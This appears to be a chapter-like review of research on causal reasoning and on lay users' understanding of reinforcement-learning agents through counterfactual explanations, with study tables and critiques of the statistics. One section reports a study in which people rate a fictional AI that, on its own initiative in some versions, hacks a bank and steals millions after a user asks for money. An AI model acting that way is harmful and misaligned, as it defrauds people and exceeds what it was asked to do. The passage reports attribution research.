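Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, asked people to diagnose an alien with two symptoms, which could be caused by a single disease or by two separate diseases. Without information about how common the diseases were, people preferred the single disease. When they had that information, they still chose the single disease in some cases where the pair was more likely, and switched only when the evidence for the pair was disproportionately strong. Some who chose an unlikely single disease later overestimated how common it had been. People set aside their preference for the single disease when they received unambiguous information about which explanation was more probable.

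A preference for simple explanations is reasonable if single causes are more common, or if the probabilities are unclear. But an owner who has watched the robot treat glass and ceramic differently may settle on "the glass" as the whole explanation, and that pair of examples can't correct this. Overestimating how common a chosen cause was could make this worse, since the owner might remember more failures with glass than there were.

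People don't always prefer simpler explanations. In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) collected real answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and from other websites. They report that simplicity did not predict which explanations people rated highly, and that people preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms. Simple laboratory choices may therefore exaggerate how much people prefer a single cause. When lay users judged agents in Peng and colleagues' study, they sometimes listed too few relevant features and sometimes too many.

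### Causes where there are none

People also see causes in unrelated events. A common experiment presents the records of fictional patients, some of whom took a medicine. Suppose 80 of 100 patients took it, and 80 percent recovered whether they took it or not. The usual measure of the medicine's effect subtracts one recovery rate from the other:

Δ*P* = P(recovery | medicine) − P(recovery | no medicine) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

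*Illusions of Causality at the Heart of Pseudoscience* (Matute, Yarritu and Vadillo, 2011) used testimony from fictional patients to lead people to believe that an ineffective medicine worked. In the testimony, 64 patients recovered after taking the medicine, far more than the 16 who recovered without it. Showing people more patients who had recovered without the treatment reduced the mistake, as did asking whether the treatment caused the recovery instead of how effective it was.

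An owner who watches only a robot's ordinary behavior gets similarly lopsided evidence. If the radio is nearly always on and the robot nearly always succeeds, the radio may seem to help. A contrastive pair adds the missing case, a run with the radio off and everything else the same. If the robot still succeeds, the owner has direct evidence that the radio wasn't helping in that situation. But if the robot's policy is partly random, a single pair can create the illusion as easily as remove it.

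### Changing several things at once

Children often fail to change one factor at a time in experiments unless someone teaches them to. In *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, Klahr and Nigam (2004) asked 112 third and fourth graders to find out what affects how far a ball rolls after leaving a ramp. The children could vary the ramp's steepness and surface, the length of the run, and the type of ball. Some were explicitly taught to change one factor at a time, while others experimented without this instruction. Afterwards, 77 percent of the instructed children had mastered the method, compared with 23 percent of the others.

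Adults have trouble too. In *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition* (1995), Kuhn, Garcia-Mila and colleagues followed adults and children through several weeks of problems with many possible causes. The adults did better, but they still mixed sound conclusions with ones drawn from comparisons in which several things had changed. The benefits of teaching may also be short-lived. In *Direct Instruction vs. Discovery* (2007), Dean and Kuhn followed fourth-graders for longer than Klahr and Nigam had, and concluded that direct instruction was neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting mastery.

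Coenen, Ruggeri and colleagues (2019) showed in *Testing One or Multiple* that changing several things at once takes fewer tests than changing one at a time when only a few candidates matter. If exactly one of sixteen switches turns on a light, flipping half of the remaining candidates each time finds it in four tests, whereas testing one at a time can take fifteen. In their experiments, people were more likely to change several things at once when there were few causes.

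In a clean contrastive pair, the technician has already isolated one variable. The owner has to do this when an edit changes both the mug and the cat, or when comparing recordings from different pairs. For example, the robot might wait when the mug is red glass in one pair and fetch the mug when it is white ceramic in another. The owner can't tell from this whether color or material made the difference. Someone who picks either one makes the same mistake as a child who changes both the ramp and the ball.

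### Explaining an act by the actor

In 1967, Jones and Harris reported in *The Attribution of Attitudes* that people underestimate how much circumstances affect behavior. In one experiment, 51 students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (in favor). When the writer had supposedly chosen the side, the estimates averaged 59.6 for the pro-Castro essay and 17.4 for the anti-Castro essay. When an instructor had supposedly assigned the side, the gap should have nearly disappeared, but the averages were still 44.1 and 22.9.

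Some of this gap may be defensible, since a person who writes fluently for an assigned side may well have some sympathy with it. *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (Malle, 2006) combined 173 studies and found an average difference close to zero between how people explain their own acts and how they explain other people's. Psychologists had long taught that people explain their own acts by circumstances and other people's by character. The result doesn't refute Jones and Harris, because it concerns the contrast between oneself and others.

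Viewers would make the corresponding mistake with a robot if they called it careless when it drops only glass mugs. A paired recording of the same robot safely carrying a ceramic mug counts against that explanation, because the policy is the same in both recordings. But viewers can still substitute another trait and conclude that the robot "dislikes glass". They may also be reluctant to infer traits they find implausible, such as a game-playing agent wanting to lose.

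### When the actor is an AI system

People don't attribute everything an AI system does to the system. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report an experiment they ran in March 2026 with about 160 people in the UK and US. Each participant read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system, after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown, steals millions of dollars by hacking accounts at a fictional bank. Participants then rated how far the AI and Brown each caused the losses, from 0 to 100.

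| Version of the story | Mean rating for the AI | Mean rating for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to make money by hacking the bank | 62 | 82 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI decides to hack the bank | 80 | 51 |
| Brown mentions needing campaign funds, and the AI chooses both the goal and the method | 78 | 48 |

Across all three versions, the average causal rating was 73 for the AI and 60 for the human. But participants rated the human as the greater cause when the AI followed explicit orders, and the AI as the greater cause when it chose the method itself. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Average blame ratings across the three versions were almost the same for the AI and the human.

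Another experiment, with 160 participants, reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants now rated the human as the greater cause, whether the AI had ordered the hacking or only asked for money. For the same vague request for money, they gave a human instructor a rating of 51 and an AI instructor 27. People therefore didn't simply blame the machine or whoever acted last. Carro and Lagnado suggest that perceived autonomy explains the difference, since people assume a human could have refused.

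In the version with explicit orders, judgments of what caused the theft also differed from judgments of what would have prevented it, much as Mandel and Lehman found. Participants thought the theft about equally unlikely without Brown's contribution and without the AI's, but they rated Brown 20 points higher as a cause. Such ratings have no right answer, and the participants read a description instead of watching an agent. The ratings still suggest that an agent's apparent autonomy could affect whether people attribute its behavior to the agent or to its instructions, even if the two mattered equally.

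### From a fact about the model to a belief about the world

When people learn what would change a system's prediction, they may conclude that the same thing would change the real outcome. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested this in two experiments with a total of 364 people from the UK and Ireland. Participants had to advise a friend on how to raise his salary. They considered nine features, including an advanced degree, hours of sleep, expensive clothes, a penthouse apartment and an office plant.

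In the first experiment, 30 people heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system used these features and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also saw a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. For each feature, all participants then rated from 0 to 100 whether people with it tend to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to increase his salary.

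The explanations raised recommendations above those of both other groups. Recommendations for an office plant and a smart watch were low overall but still higher with the explanation. For education and employment sector, which people already believed to affect pay, the explanations made no significant difference.

People who saw explanations were more willing to act on a feature than those who saw only the system's prediction, but they did not rate the features as significantly better predictors of salary. This makes their willingness harder to defend on the grounds that a feature that predicts salary could also affect it. The effect was small, however, and Tešić and Hahn considered the first experiment underpowered.

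They repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave half of them a warning. For people who saw explanations, the warning was that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher pay. The explanations again raised recommendations, and the warning lowered them to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. That was still above the level of people who had heard nothing about AI, because in this larger experiment the prediction alone also made people readier to recommend the features.

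The explanation stated which features the model used, so participants could not misjudge that. Their mistake was to infer that a feature matters in the world because it matters to the model. The opposite mistake would be to assume that a robot must respond to glass because glass is slippery. Testing for that requires a different experiment, in which people have to work out for themselves which features the agent uses.

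## Experiments in which people name the features an agent uses

Researchers have run two experiments in which people with no training in machine learning picked, from a short list, the on-screen objects they thought mattered to an agent playing Atari games. Both are early work, and the agents were small neural networks far simpler than the agents in use in 2026.

### Finding the agent that can't see its own ship

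The earlier experiment, in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, used the two Space Invaders agents described above, a normal one and one that couldn't see its own ship. Olson and colleagues recruited 60 people at Oregon State University, about half of them undergraduates, and split them into two groups of 30.

Participants played the game for five minutes and then watched a video of each agent playing a full game. The researchers told them that one agent's sensors were malfunctioning. Participants then chose which agent it was, or "can't tell", and which of four things it couldn't see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

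Participants then worked through 20 examples, ten per agent, in random order. Each example had three images: the original screen, a changed screen in which the agent would supposedly act differently, and a copy of the original with the differences highlighted in blue. For each example, participants ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. At the end, they saw a table and a bar chart of their own total ticks for each agent, and answered the two opening questions again.

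One group saw changed screens that a neural network had generated. The other saw nearest-neighbor examples, which were real screens from a recording of 25 million steps of play. For each original screen, a program searched the recording for the most similar moment at which the agent had acted differently, measuring similarity by the activity inside the agent's network. A fixed rule picked the original screens for both groups, so the researchers could not select flattering ones.

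| Group and answer | Before the examples | After the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images: found the flawed agent | 17 of 30, or 57% (39–73) | 27 of 30, or 90% (74–97) |
| Generated images: also named the ship | 0 of 30 (0–11) | 18 of 30, or 60% (42–75) |
| Nearest neighbors: found the flawed agent | 19 of 30, or 63% (46–78) | 14 of 30, or 47% (30–64) |
| Nearest neighbors: also named the ship | 0 of 30 (0–11) | 5 of 30, or 17% (7–34) |

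The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated here by Wilson's method. They are wide because the groups were small. With generated images, the true rate of naming the flaw could be anywhere from a little under half to three-quarters. That whole range is far above the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing, given two agents and four possible flaws.

The improvement in finding the flawed agent is also hard to attribute to chance. The published totals don't show which individuals changed their answers, but even in the least favorable case consistent with those totals, 13 people switched to the right answer and three switched away from it. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

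Nobody named the ship before seeing the examples, although 36 of the 60 had picked the right agent. If everyone had guessed at random, seven or eight people would have got both answers right, and the chance that nobody would is about 1 in 3,000. People apparently avoided the correct answer, perhaps because it seems absurd that an agent could play well without seeing its own ship. This makes the 17 percent in the nearest-neighbor group hard to interpret. It is barely better than random guessing but clearly better than the same people did after the videos.

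### What happened in the nearest-neighbor group

The paper appears to contradict itself about this group. One passage states that both kinds of example significantly helped participants find the flawed agent, with *p* = 0.0009 for nearest neighbors. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) But the paper's table shows correct answers falling from 19 to 14, and a later passage describes the same drop.

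The table's counts explain the discrepancy. Before the examples, nine people were wrong, 19 were right and two couldn't tell. Afterwards the numbers were nine, 14 and seven. Treating the first set as the expected values gives

χ² = (9 − 9)²/9 + (14 − 19)²/19 + (7 − 2)²/2 ≈ 13.8

which corresponds to a *p*-value of just under 0.001. The same calculation for the generated images gives 0.0011, exactly the published figure. This test detects any change in the pattern of answers, whether for better or worse, and here nearly all of the 13.8 comes from the rise in "can't tell". The significant result therefore shows that answers changed, and the change was not an improvement.

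The experiment also doesn't firmly establish that nearest-neighbor examples do harm. Olson and colleagues report *p* = 0.1432 for the fall in correct answers. A test on paired answers would give about 0.06 even if nobody had switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Their comment that no explanation is better than a bad one is plausible, but this group is too small to prove it. The number of wrong answers stayed at nine, so the overall effect was to make people less sure.

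The difference between the two groups after the examples, 27 correct against 14, is much too large to be chance. Both groups had the highlights, the checkboxes, the charts and a second attempt at the questions, so the kind of changed screen must explain why only one group improved. However, the researchers used a stronger setting to generate the flawed agent's images, to make the changes easy to see, and some of the visible contrast between the two agents may have come from that setting.

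### Naming what matters most to three Pac-Man agents

Participants in the Space Invaders study only had to find something an agent ignored. *GANterfactual-RL* asked people what mattered most to each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The first learned from the ordinary game score, which gives the most points for eating ghosts after they turn blue. The second earned reward only for eating power pills, which turn the ghosts blue. The third earned a small reward for every step it survived, so ordinary ghosts mattered most to it.

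The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. For each agent, every participant saw five screens and the action the agent took in each. A program had selected these screens as important moments in the agent's play. A control group saw nothing else. The other two groups also had a slider under each screen that gradually turned it into a counterfactual image, made by Olson and colleagues' method for one group and by the new method for the other.

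Participants then picked up to two objects from a list of six: Pac-Man, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They scored a point if they picked the right object alone or together with Pac-Man, whose position matters to every agent.

| Group | Participants analyzed | Mean score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| New method | 23 | 1.65 |

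There are 21 ways to pick one or two objects from six, and two of them earn the point, so picking at random would give an average total of about 0.3. Someone who knew to ignore Pac-Man and named one of the other five objects at random would average 0.6. The control group scored only slightly above 0.6. People who saw the new images did roughly twice as well as the control group (*p* = 0.001), but they missed the right object almost half the time.

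The evidence that the older images helped is weaker. The researchers had predicted that these images would mislead people and tested only for that, which gave *p* = 0.953. A value that high means the difference went the other way. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.09, which is suggestive at best. *GANterfactual-RL* nevertheless counts the higher score as evidence that even these images improved understanding.

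The groups also shrank unequally. The researchers recruited 30 people for each and excluded those who gave nonsensical answers, finished far too quickly, or never looked at the counterfactual images for one or more agents. The last rule could not remove anyone from the control group, which had no such images, so it favored the counterfactual groups by removing some of their least attentive members. This bias probably doesn't explain the main result, because the new method's group would still have had a mean of about 1.27 if all seven people missing from it had scored zero. But the new method's advantage over the older one (*p* = 0.038) is less certain, and its group fell below the 28 people the researchers had calculated they needed.

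Participants then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, first to score the most points and then to survive the longest. The researchers used these choices to measure whether people trusted the right agent for each goal. Neither kind of counterfactual image improved the choices, probably because choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. Someone who knew exactly what drove each agent's behavior could still choose the wrong one by assuming, as people often do, that an agent that survives longer will score more. The third agent survived about nine times as long as the first but scored less than half as many points.

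The images also didn't make people more satisfied. On a five-point scale, the control group rated its explanations 3.77 on average after the object-naming task, compared with 3.20 for the group that saw the older images. For the new images, the researchers tested only whether satisfaction was higher than in the control group, and the *p*-value of 0.996 indicates that it was lower. In his later dissertation, *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Huber describes the control group as significantly more satisfied than both of the others. He suggests that visual glitches and the extra mental effort may have annoyed people. The control group also didn't know what it was missing, while the other groups could focus on the faults in what they saw.

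### How people found the flaw in mostly invalid images

*GANterfactual-RL* also measured the validity of both methods' images for five agents.

| Agent | Possible actions | Validity, older method | Validity, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, normal | 6 | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its ship | 6 | 17% | 53% |
| Pac-Man, ordinary score | 5 | 28% | 59% |
| Pac-Man, power pills | 5 | 20% | 49% |
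| Pac-Man, survival | 5 | 20% | 46% |

An agent that ignored the intended action would still match it about 17 percent of the time, because there are six possible actions. In Space Invaders, the agent's choices matched the intended action no more often than this when it was given the older method's images. Yet 27 of 30 people had used such images to identify the flawed agent.

These figures may understate the validity of the examples participants saw. The agents normally receive four successive frames, which let them detect motion, but the test gave them the same altered frame four times. The participants' examples also came from a rule that favored actions requiring a large change.

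*SAFE-RL* (2024) also tested the older method and got a very different result. The method changed the agent's action in every test case, in both Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, but it did so by generating the same scenes repeatedly. A generator that has learned one stock scene for each action could achieve perfect validity without explaining anything about the original screen. Validity evidently depends a lot on the agent and on how the generator was trained. The 17 and 18 percent figures are a better guide to the user study because they come from the same two Space Invaders agents as the study and use the original published code.

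People could have found the flaw without relying on any single valid example, because the ship never moved in the flawed agent's images but sometimes did in the normal agent's.

The older generator's design helps explain why the ship stayed still. The generator redraws a screen from two inputs, a compressed description of the original and the agent's probability of taking each action. During training, a second network is trained to predict those probabilities from the description alone, and the system learns to remove the information that allows this. Information about objects that correlate with the agent's action therefore has to come from the probabilities, while everything else can stay in the description. When the researchers change the probabilities, those objects tend to change and the rest stay where they were.

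The images can therefore show which objects are associated with the agent's actions, even if the agent wouldn't take the intended action when shown those images. Unlike in the mug example, participants apparently relied on what stayed the same across many images instead of what changed in one pair. If the generator moved the ship in half of the images for an agent that used the ship, the chance of ten images in a row without movement would be only about one in a thousand.

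Spotting patterns this way depends on what the generator can draw. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that small objects, such as bullets, occasionally disappear from their images, and a viewer could mistake this for evidence that bullets affect the agent's choices. Saulières reproduces an image from the same method with no Ms. Pac-Man in it, although the agent is supposed to be moving her left. The approach is also better suited to finding an object the agent ignores than to ranking the objects it uses. That may be why the older images helped so much with Space Invaders and only slightly, if at all, with Pac-Man.

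The nearest-neighbor examples had almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They were real screens paired with actions the agent had taken, though some of those actions may have been random moves the agent made to explore the game. A search for a similar screen with a different action would tend to pick these out. Even with 25 million steps to search, the closest match could also have many more aliens than the original, or come from a game that had just restarted. In one example for the flawed agent, the ship had moved, which hid the clue people needed.

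Small changes therefore seem to have mattered more than realism. In a separate test, 30 people rated the realism of the generated Space Invaders images at 4.00 out of 6, compared with 4.97 for real screens, yet the generated images were far more useful. The better images in the Pac-Man study also changed less, leaving between 45 and 73 percent of pixel values untouched, compared with about a third for the older method. But they were more valid too, so the study can't show which property helped.

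### Highlights, short lists and tallies

After each example, participants in the Space Invaders study reported which part of it they had used. The most common answer in the generated-image group was "mostly highlights" (34 percent of 600 responses), while in the nearest-neighbor group it was both parts equally (39 percent). Highlights are useful when only a few things differ between the images, but they added to the confusion when much of the screen differed. One participant couldn't tell which image a highlight belonged to.

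Highlighting what an agent attends to in a single screen seems to help people less than showing them a counterfactual. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested such highlights, known as saliency maps, with 133 people and three Pac-Man agents. As in the later counterfactual study, participants picked the objects most important to each agent's strategy. The maps made no significant difference to their scores. One participant wondered whether an agent that "looked" around more was better than one that focused on a small area. With a saliency map, people have to work out how the highlighted object affects the action, whereas a contrastive pair shows them a possible answer. The maps were also harder to follow because they appeared on moving video, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

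The short lists made the tasks easier by ruling out most wrong answers. For example, participants couldn't blame the flawed agent's reaction speed or suggest that it had a different goal. They also knew that exactly one of the two agents had a fault and that the fault was in its sensors, two things a robot's owner usually doesn't know. But people can still miss the right answer when it is on the list, since the ship was there from the start and nobody chose it.

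The tallies may have mattered most, because they combined many uncertain impressions into one comparison. If someone independently ticks "ship" for each example with a probability of 70 percent for the normal agent and 40 percent for the flawed agent, the normal agent has more ticks only 42 percent of the time after one example of each. After ten of each, it has more ticks 88 percent of the time. One participant wrote that the bar graph influenced their decision most. Another, in the nearest-neighbor group, suspected that the flawed agent couldn't see the barriers until the charts showed that the participant had ticked "barriers" almost every time.

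The researchers chose this design after people in early trials felt overwhelmed when they could return to the examples or videos. They didn't test a version without the highlights or the tallies, so it is unclear how many of the 60 percent who named the flaw needed them. The chart also summarized only the participants' own judgments, so if a misleading image had led someone to tick the wrong object ten times, the chart would have made that mistake look like strong evidence.

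### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) still cite the rise from 57 to 90 percent, and the later user studies they list address different questions. They propose replacing human participants with language models that use explanations to repair faulty agents, but warn that the results may not apply to people. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far used counterfactuals for such agents only in simplified settings, like grid worlds and Atari games.

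Other recent studies differ in who took part or in what participants were shown. *CausalXRL* (2026) recruited eight expert players of strategy games and showed them diagrams of causes. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) let people search for video clips of an agent's behavior, and the participants who looked for faults already had some knowledge of AI. Peng and colleagues did ask lay users to identify changed features in robot tasks, in the training experiment covered later.

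The closest successor is an experiment by Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They trained agents to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world. The recipes were invented and included ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. They trained each agent in only one layout, then moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent failed or took an inefficient route.

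The 70 participants, none of them AI experts, watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent would have expected to see if it were to act correctly. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four changes to complete an explanation of the failure, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

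| What the researchers changed | Correct without generated images | Correct with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 33% | 86% |
| Blocked an object the recipe needed | 27% | 62% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 42% | 84% |
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 3% | 27% |
| All four together | 27% | 65% |

Unlike in the Pac-Man study, people who saw the generated images were also more satisfied, reported more trust and found the task less demanding. But the task was easier in one important respect, because the generated image showed the layout the agent expected. Participants could often find the answer by comparing that image with the snapshot, without understanding the agent's policy. Singh and colleagues also don't report how often the agent would have acted correctly in the scenes their images showed.

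The last kind of change removed an object that the agent depended on but the recipe didn't need. The agent had never practiced without the object and went wrong when it disappeared. Only one of the 33 people who saw no generated images identified the cause, which is no better than guessing. The images showed what the agent expected, and ten of the 37 people who saw them identified the cause. The other 27 gave a different explanation.

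## Experiments in which people infer an agent's goals or predict its actions

A robot's owner may care less about which features drive the robot than about what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. Researchers can also score answers to those questions more easily, because they don't need to know which features the network uses. They can check a prediction by running the policy in the new situation, and a guess about goals by comparing it with the reward they used in training.

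But a correct prediction doesn't show that someone knows what drives the agent. Suppose the robot waits whenever the mug is glass or there is a cat. An owner who believes that only cats matter will be right about every kitchen with a cat. Conversely, if a robot detects a mug only when its color differs from the table's, an owner might know that color matters and still predict the wrong action on every red table.

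Gyevnar and Towers add that the next action can be easy to guess, for instance if an agent nearly always moves forward. A single action also reveals little about an agent that needs hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Asking people about the agent's goal covers the whole run, but it can't distinguish two robots that pursue the same goal using different features, such as one that finds mugs by shape and another that finds them by color.

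*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) sets out a study in which some participants predict a robot's path through a new environment and explain their reasoning in a text box. The aim is to find out how explaining affects learning, but the written explanations would also reveal some correct predictions that rest on mistaken reasoning.

### Showing where the other action would have led

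In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) asked people what three simulated cars valued. Each car had learned to drive on a highway from rewards for changing lanes, going fast and keeping to the right-most lane, but the sizes of the rewards differed between cars. One car earned 8 points for the right-most lane, 3 for a lane change and 1 for speed, while another earned 8 for speed and 1 for the right-most lane. All three lost 3 points for a crash.

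The COViz method changes the driving agent's action but not the situation. At a chosen moment, the program forces the car to take its second-choice action, then lets the policy drive on for a few steps. Viewers see a video of the car's real path, with a red rectangle marking where the alternative would have taken it. The comparison gives them evidence of what the policy favors, though it can't show which feature of the traffic prompted the choice. If the car stays in the right-most lane when it could have pulled out and sped up, the policy probably favors being in that lane over going faster.

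Some participants instead saw a reward decomposition, a bar chart of how much of each type of reward the agent expected, and some saw both. After watching an agent in four scenarios, participants compared its rewards two at a time, for example saying whether the car prioritized high speed or changing lanes.

In the first study, the researchers analyzed data from 115 of the 147 people they recruited, and each person saw one type of explanation. In the second, they analyzed data from 49 of 50 people, and each person saw all three types, each with a different car. On average, participants rated their knowledge of AI as low.

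| What participants saw | Participants in study 1 | Correct in study 1 | Correct in study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of the car's driving only | 27 | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 30 | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 31 | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars together | 27 | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Everyone in the second study saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study doesn't have this problem and produced almost the same figure. Amitai and colleagues report no test of COViz alone against the plain clips, so the rise from 31 to 42 percent may be due to chance. They cite an earlier experiment with a simple strategy game in which, similarly, saliency maps and reward bars significantly improved people's understanding of the agent only when shown together.

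It is also unclear how these scores compare with guessing, because the paper doesn't give a chance rate. The sample question has two answers, so guessing would get 50 percent, and by that standard only the combination helped people beat chance. The paper states that COViz and the bars each led to better-than-random performance, which would require a lower chance rate.

The combination helped most with a car whose two strongest preferences were for changing lanes and for the right-most lane. These preferences are hard to tell apart by watching the car, since it often has to change lanes to reach the right-most one.

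COViz also depends on which moments the program selects. A car that makes one unwanted move can often undo it straight away, and then the two paths look nearly the same. The researchers therefore ranked moments by

|*V*(*s*ᵣ) − *V*(*s*ₐ)|

where *s*ᵣ is the situation at the end of the real path, *s*ₐ is the one at the end of the alternative path, and *V* is the agent's own estimate of the reward to come. In a further experiment, they sampled moments from the agent's typical driving instead. For the less informative moments, people did worse than a coin toss with either explanation alone, and only the combination did better.

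People's confidence didn't reflect these differences in accuracy. In the first study, average confidence on a five-point scale was 4.04 with COViz and 4.03 with the combination, although the combination group got 50% more answers right. When participants in the second study ranked the three types, 28 of 49 put COViz first and 26 put the combination last.

### Guessing what a Pac-Man agent wants

For comparison, Towers and colleagues tested four types of explanation in a Ms. Pac-Man study, none of them counterfactual. The 100 participants answered four questions with each type, choosing each time whether the agent's goal was to eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life.

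| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similar moments | A video of what the agent did from a similar situation in its training | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A description in words of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

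Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, and only the video was clearly better than that for every goal. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with nine or fewer for each of the other types of explanation. Neither prior knowledge of AI nor familiarity with the game predicted who did well. Every condition included an explanation, so we can't tell how much people would have worked out from the game screen alone.

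People had particular trouble identifying the goal of the agent trained to lose lives. Of the 100 answers people gave after watching a video of it, 45 were right, 28 named energy pills and ghosts, and 21 named survival. With saliency maps, the most common answer was eating dots, which 37 people chose. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map works only if the network relies on the same objects that people consider important for a given goal. A viewer who sees highlighted dots will naturally think of eating them.

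About half of the people who saw reward forecasts recognized this agent, but it was the only one with negative forecasts, so they could identify it by the minus sign alone.

People who read descriptions of the next action seemed to fall back on their assumptions. In 400 answers, they chose survival 144 times and losing a life 86 times, when each was correct 100 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots. That can't fully explain the answers, because participants chose energy pills and ghosts, also a sensible goal, only 59 times. The preference for survival also inflated the score for the surviving agent. Participants were right about that agent 46.5 percent of the time, but someone who ignored the explanations and answered "survive" as often as they did would have been right 36 percent of the time.

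Participants also rated their confidence in every answer. The table gives the share of answers that were correct and the total number of answers at each confidence level.

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar moments | 80% of 5 | 31% of 32 | 49% of 92 | 56% of 213 | 60% of 58 |
| Reward forecast | 56% of 16 | 31% of 72 | 33% of 132 | 37% of 149 | 35% of 31 |
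| Next action | 56% of 9 | 29% of 42 | 29% of 129 | 30% of 172 | 21% of 48 |
| Saliency map | 21% of 14 | 17% of 83 | 25% of 115 | 24% of 143 | 24% of 45 |

People were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38 percent of those 859 were right. Confidence carried some information when people had watched the video. They were then right in 57 percent of the answers they felt confident or very confident about, and in 46 percent of the rest. For the other three types, the gap was about three percentage points or less, and for the next-action descriptions it ran the wrong way. An engineer who kept only the confident answers would have gained very little. (The high scores among very unconfident answers come from only a handful of people.)

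Participants' ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated how well they understood the next-action descriptions at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.56 for the video, although their accuracy with the descriptions was close to chance. The reward forecasts received the lowest ratings on every question but led to the second-best accuracy.

### Predicting moves in a grid world

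Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER's counterfactual examples in a game on a five-by-five grid, where an agent has to shoot a dragon along a clear row or column. If trees or walls are in the way, the agent can chop them down or walk around them. RACCER searches for a situation that the agent could reach from the current one in a few moves, and where it would take a different action. It favors situations reached by moves the agent would be likely to make, and ones that random events in the game are unlikely to prevent.

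The comparison group saw examples from GANterfactual-RL, the newer of the two methods in the Pac-Man object-naming task. After excluding people who failed attention checks, Gajcin and Dusparic analyzed responses from 63 people who saw RACCER's examples and 58 who saw the others. For each of two agents, participants studied ten situations, each shown with the agent's action and two altered situations, one in which the agent would chop and one in which it would shoot. They then predicted what the agent would do in ten new situations, with no explanations shown. The RACCER group got 76.2 percent right and the comparison group 70.9 percent (*p* = 0.0185, in a one-sided test of whether the RACCER group did better).

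Because the situations were new, participants couldn't score well just by repeating an explanation. But every participant had seen counterfactuals, so the study can't show that either kind helped. Anyone who knows the rules can predict, without seeing counterfactuals, that a competent agent with a clear shot will take it. The program the researchers used to pick out important moments initially returned mostly moments like this, and they had to modify it to get more variety.

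The small difference between the groups also suggests that people relied on more than the examples. In a separate test on this game, all of RACCER's examples were valid, compared with 58 percent of the other method's. If people had relied heavily on the examples, the misleading ones should have made the groups differ by more than five percentage points. However, the researchers filtered the study's material for realism, so the comparison group may have seen fewer invalid examples than that test suggests.

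Participants then said which agent they would choose to keep costs down and which to finish quickly. One agent walked around walls because chopping them was expensive, while the other chopped straight through. The RACCER group chose correctly 53 percent of the time and the comparison group 59 percent, where guessing would get 50 percent. The difference between the groups was not significant. Participants could predict about three-quarters of the agents' moves but could barely tell which agent kept costs down. Gajcin (2025) suggests in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that examples about single decisions are better suited to predicting an action than to inferring an agent's overall preferences.

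### "Even if" examples

Gajcin's dissertation also tests semifactuals, altered situations in which the agent's choice stays the same. One might show that the agent still wouldn't shoot if a tree disappeared. In the same dragon game, 90 people in three groups studied nine situations with semifactuals and then predicted the agent's actions in new ones. They were right 68.6 percent of the time with a method adapted from work on classifiers, and 75.0 and 77.6 percent of the time with two methods Gajcin designed for agents, but the differences were not significant.

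The study split 90 people into three groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference of nine percentage points. It also had no group without explanations, so the null result applies only to the choice between methods, not to whether semifactuals help at all.

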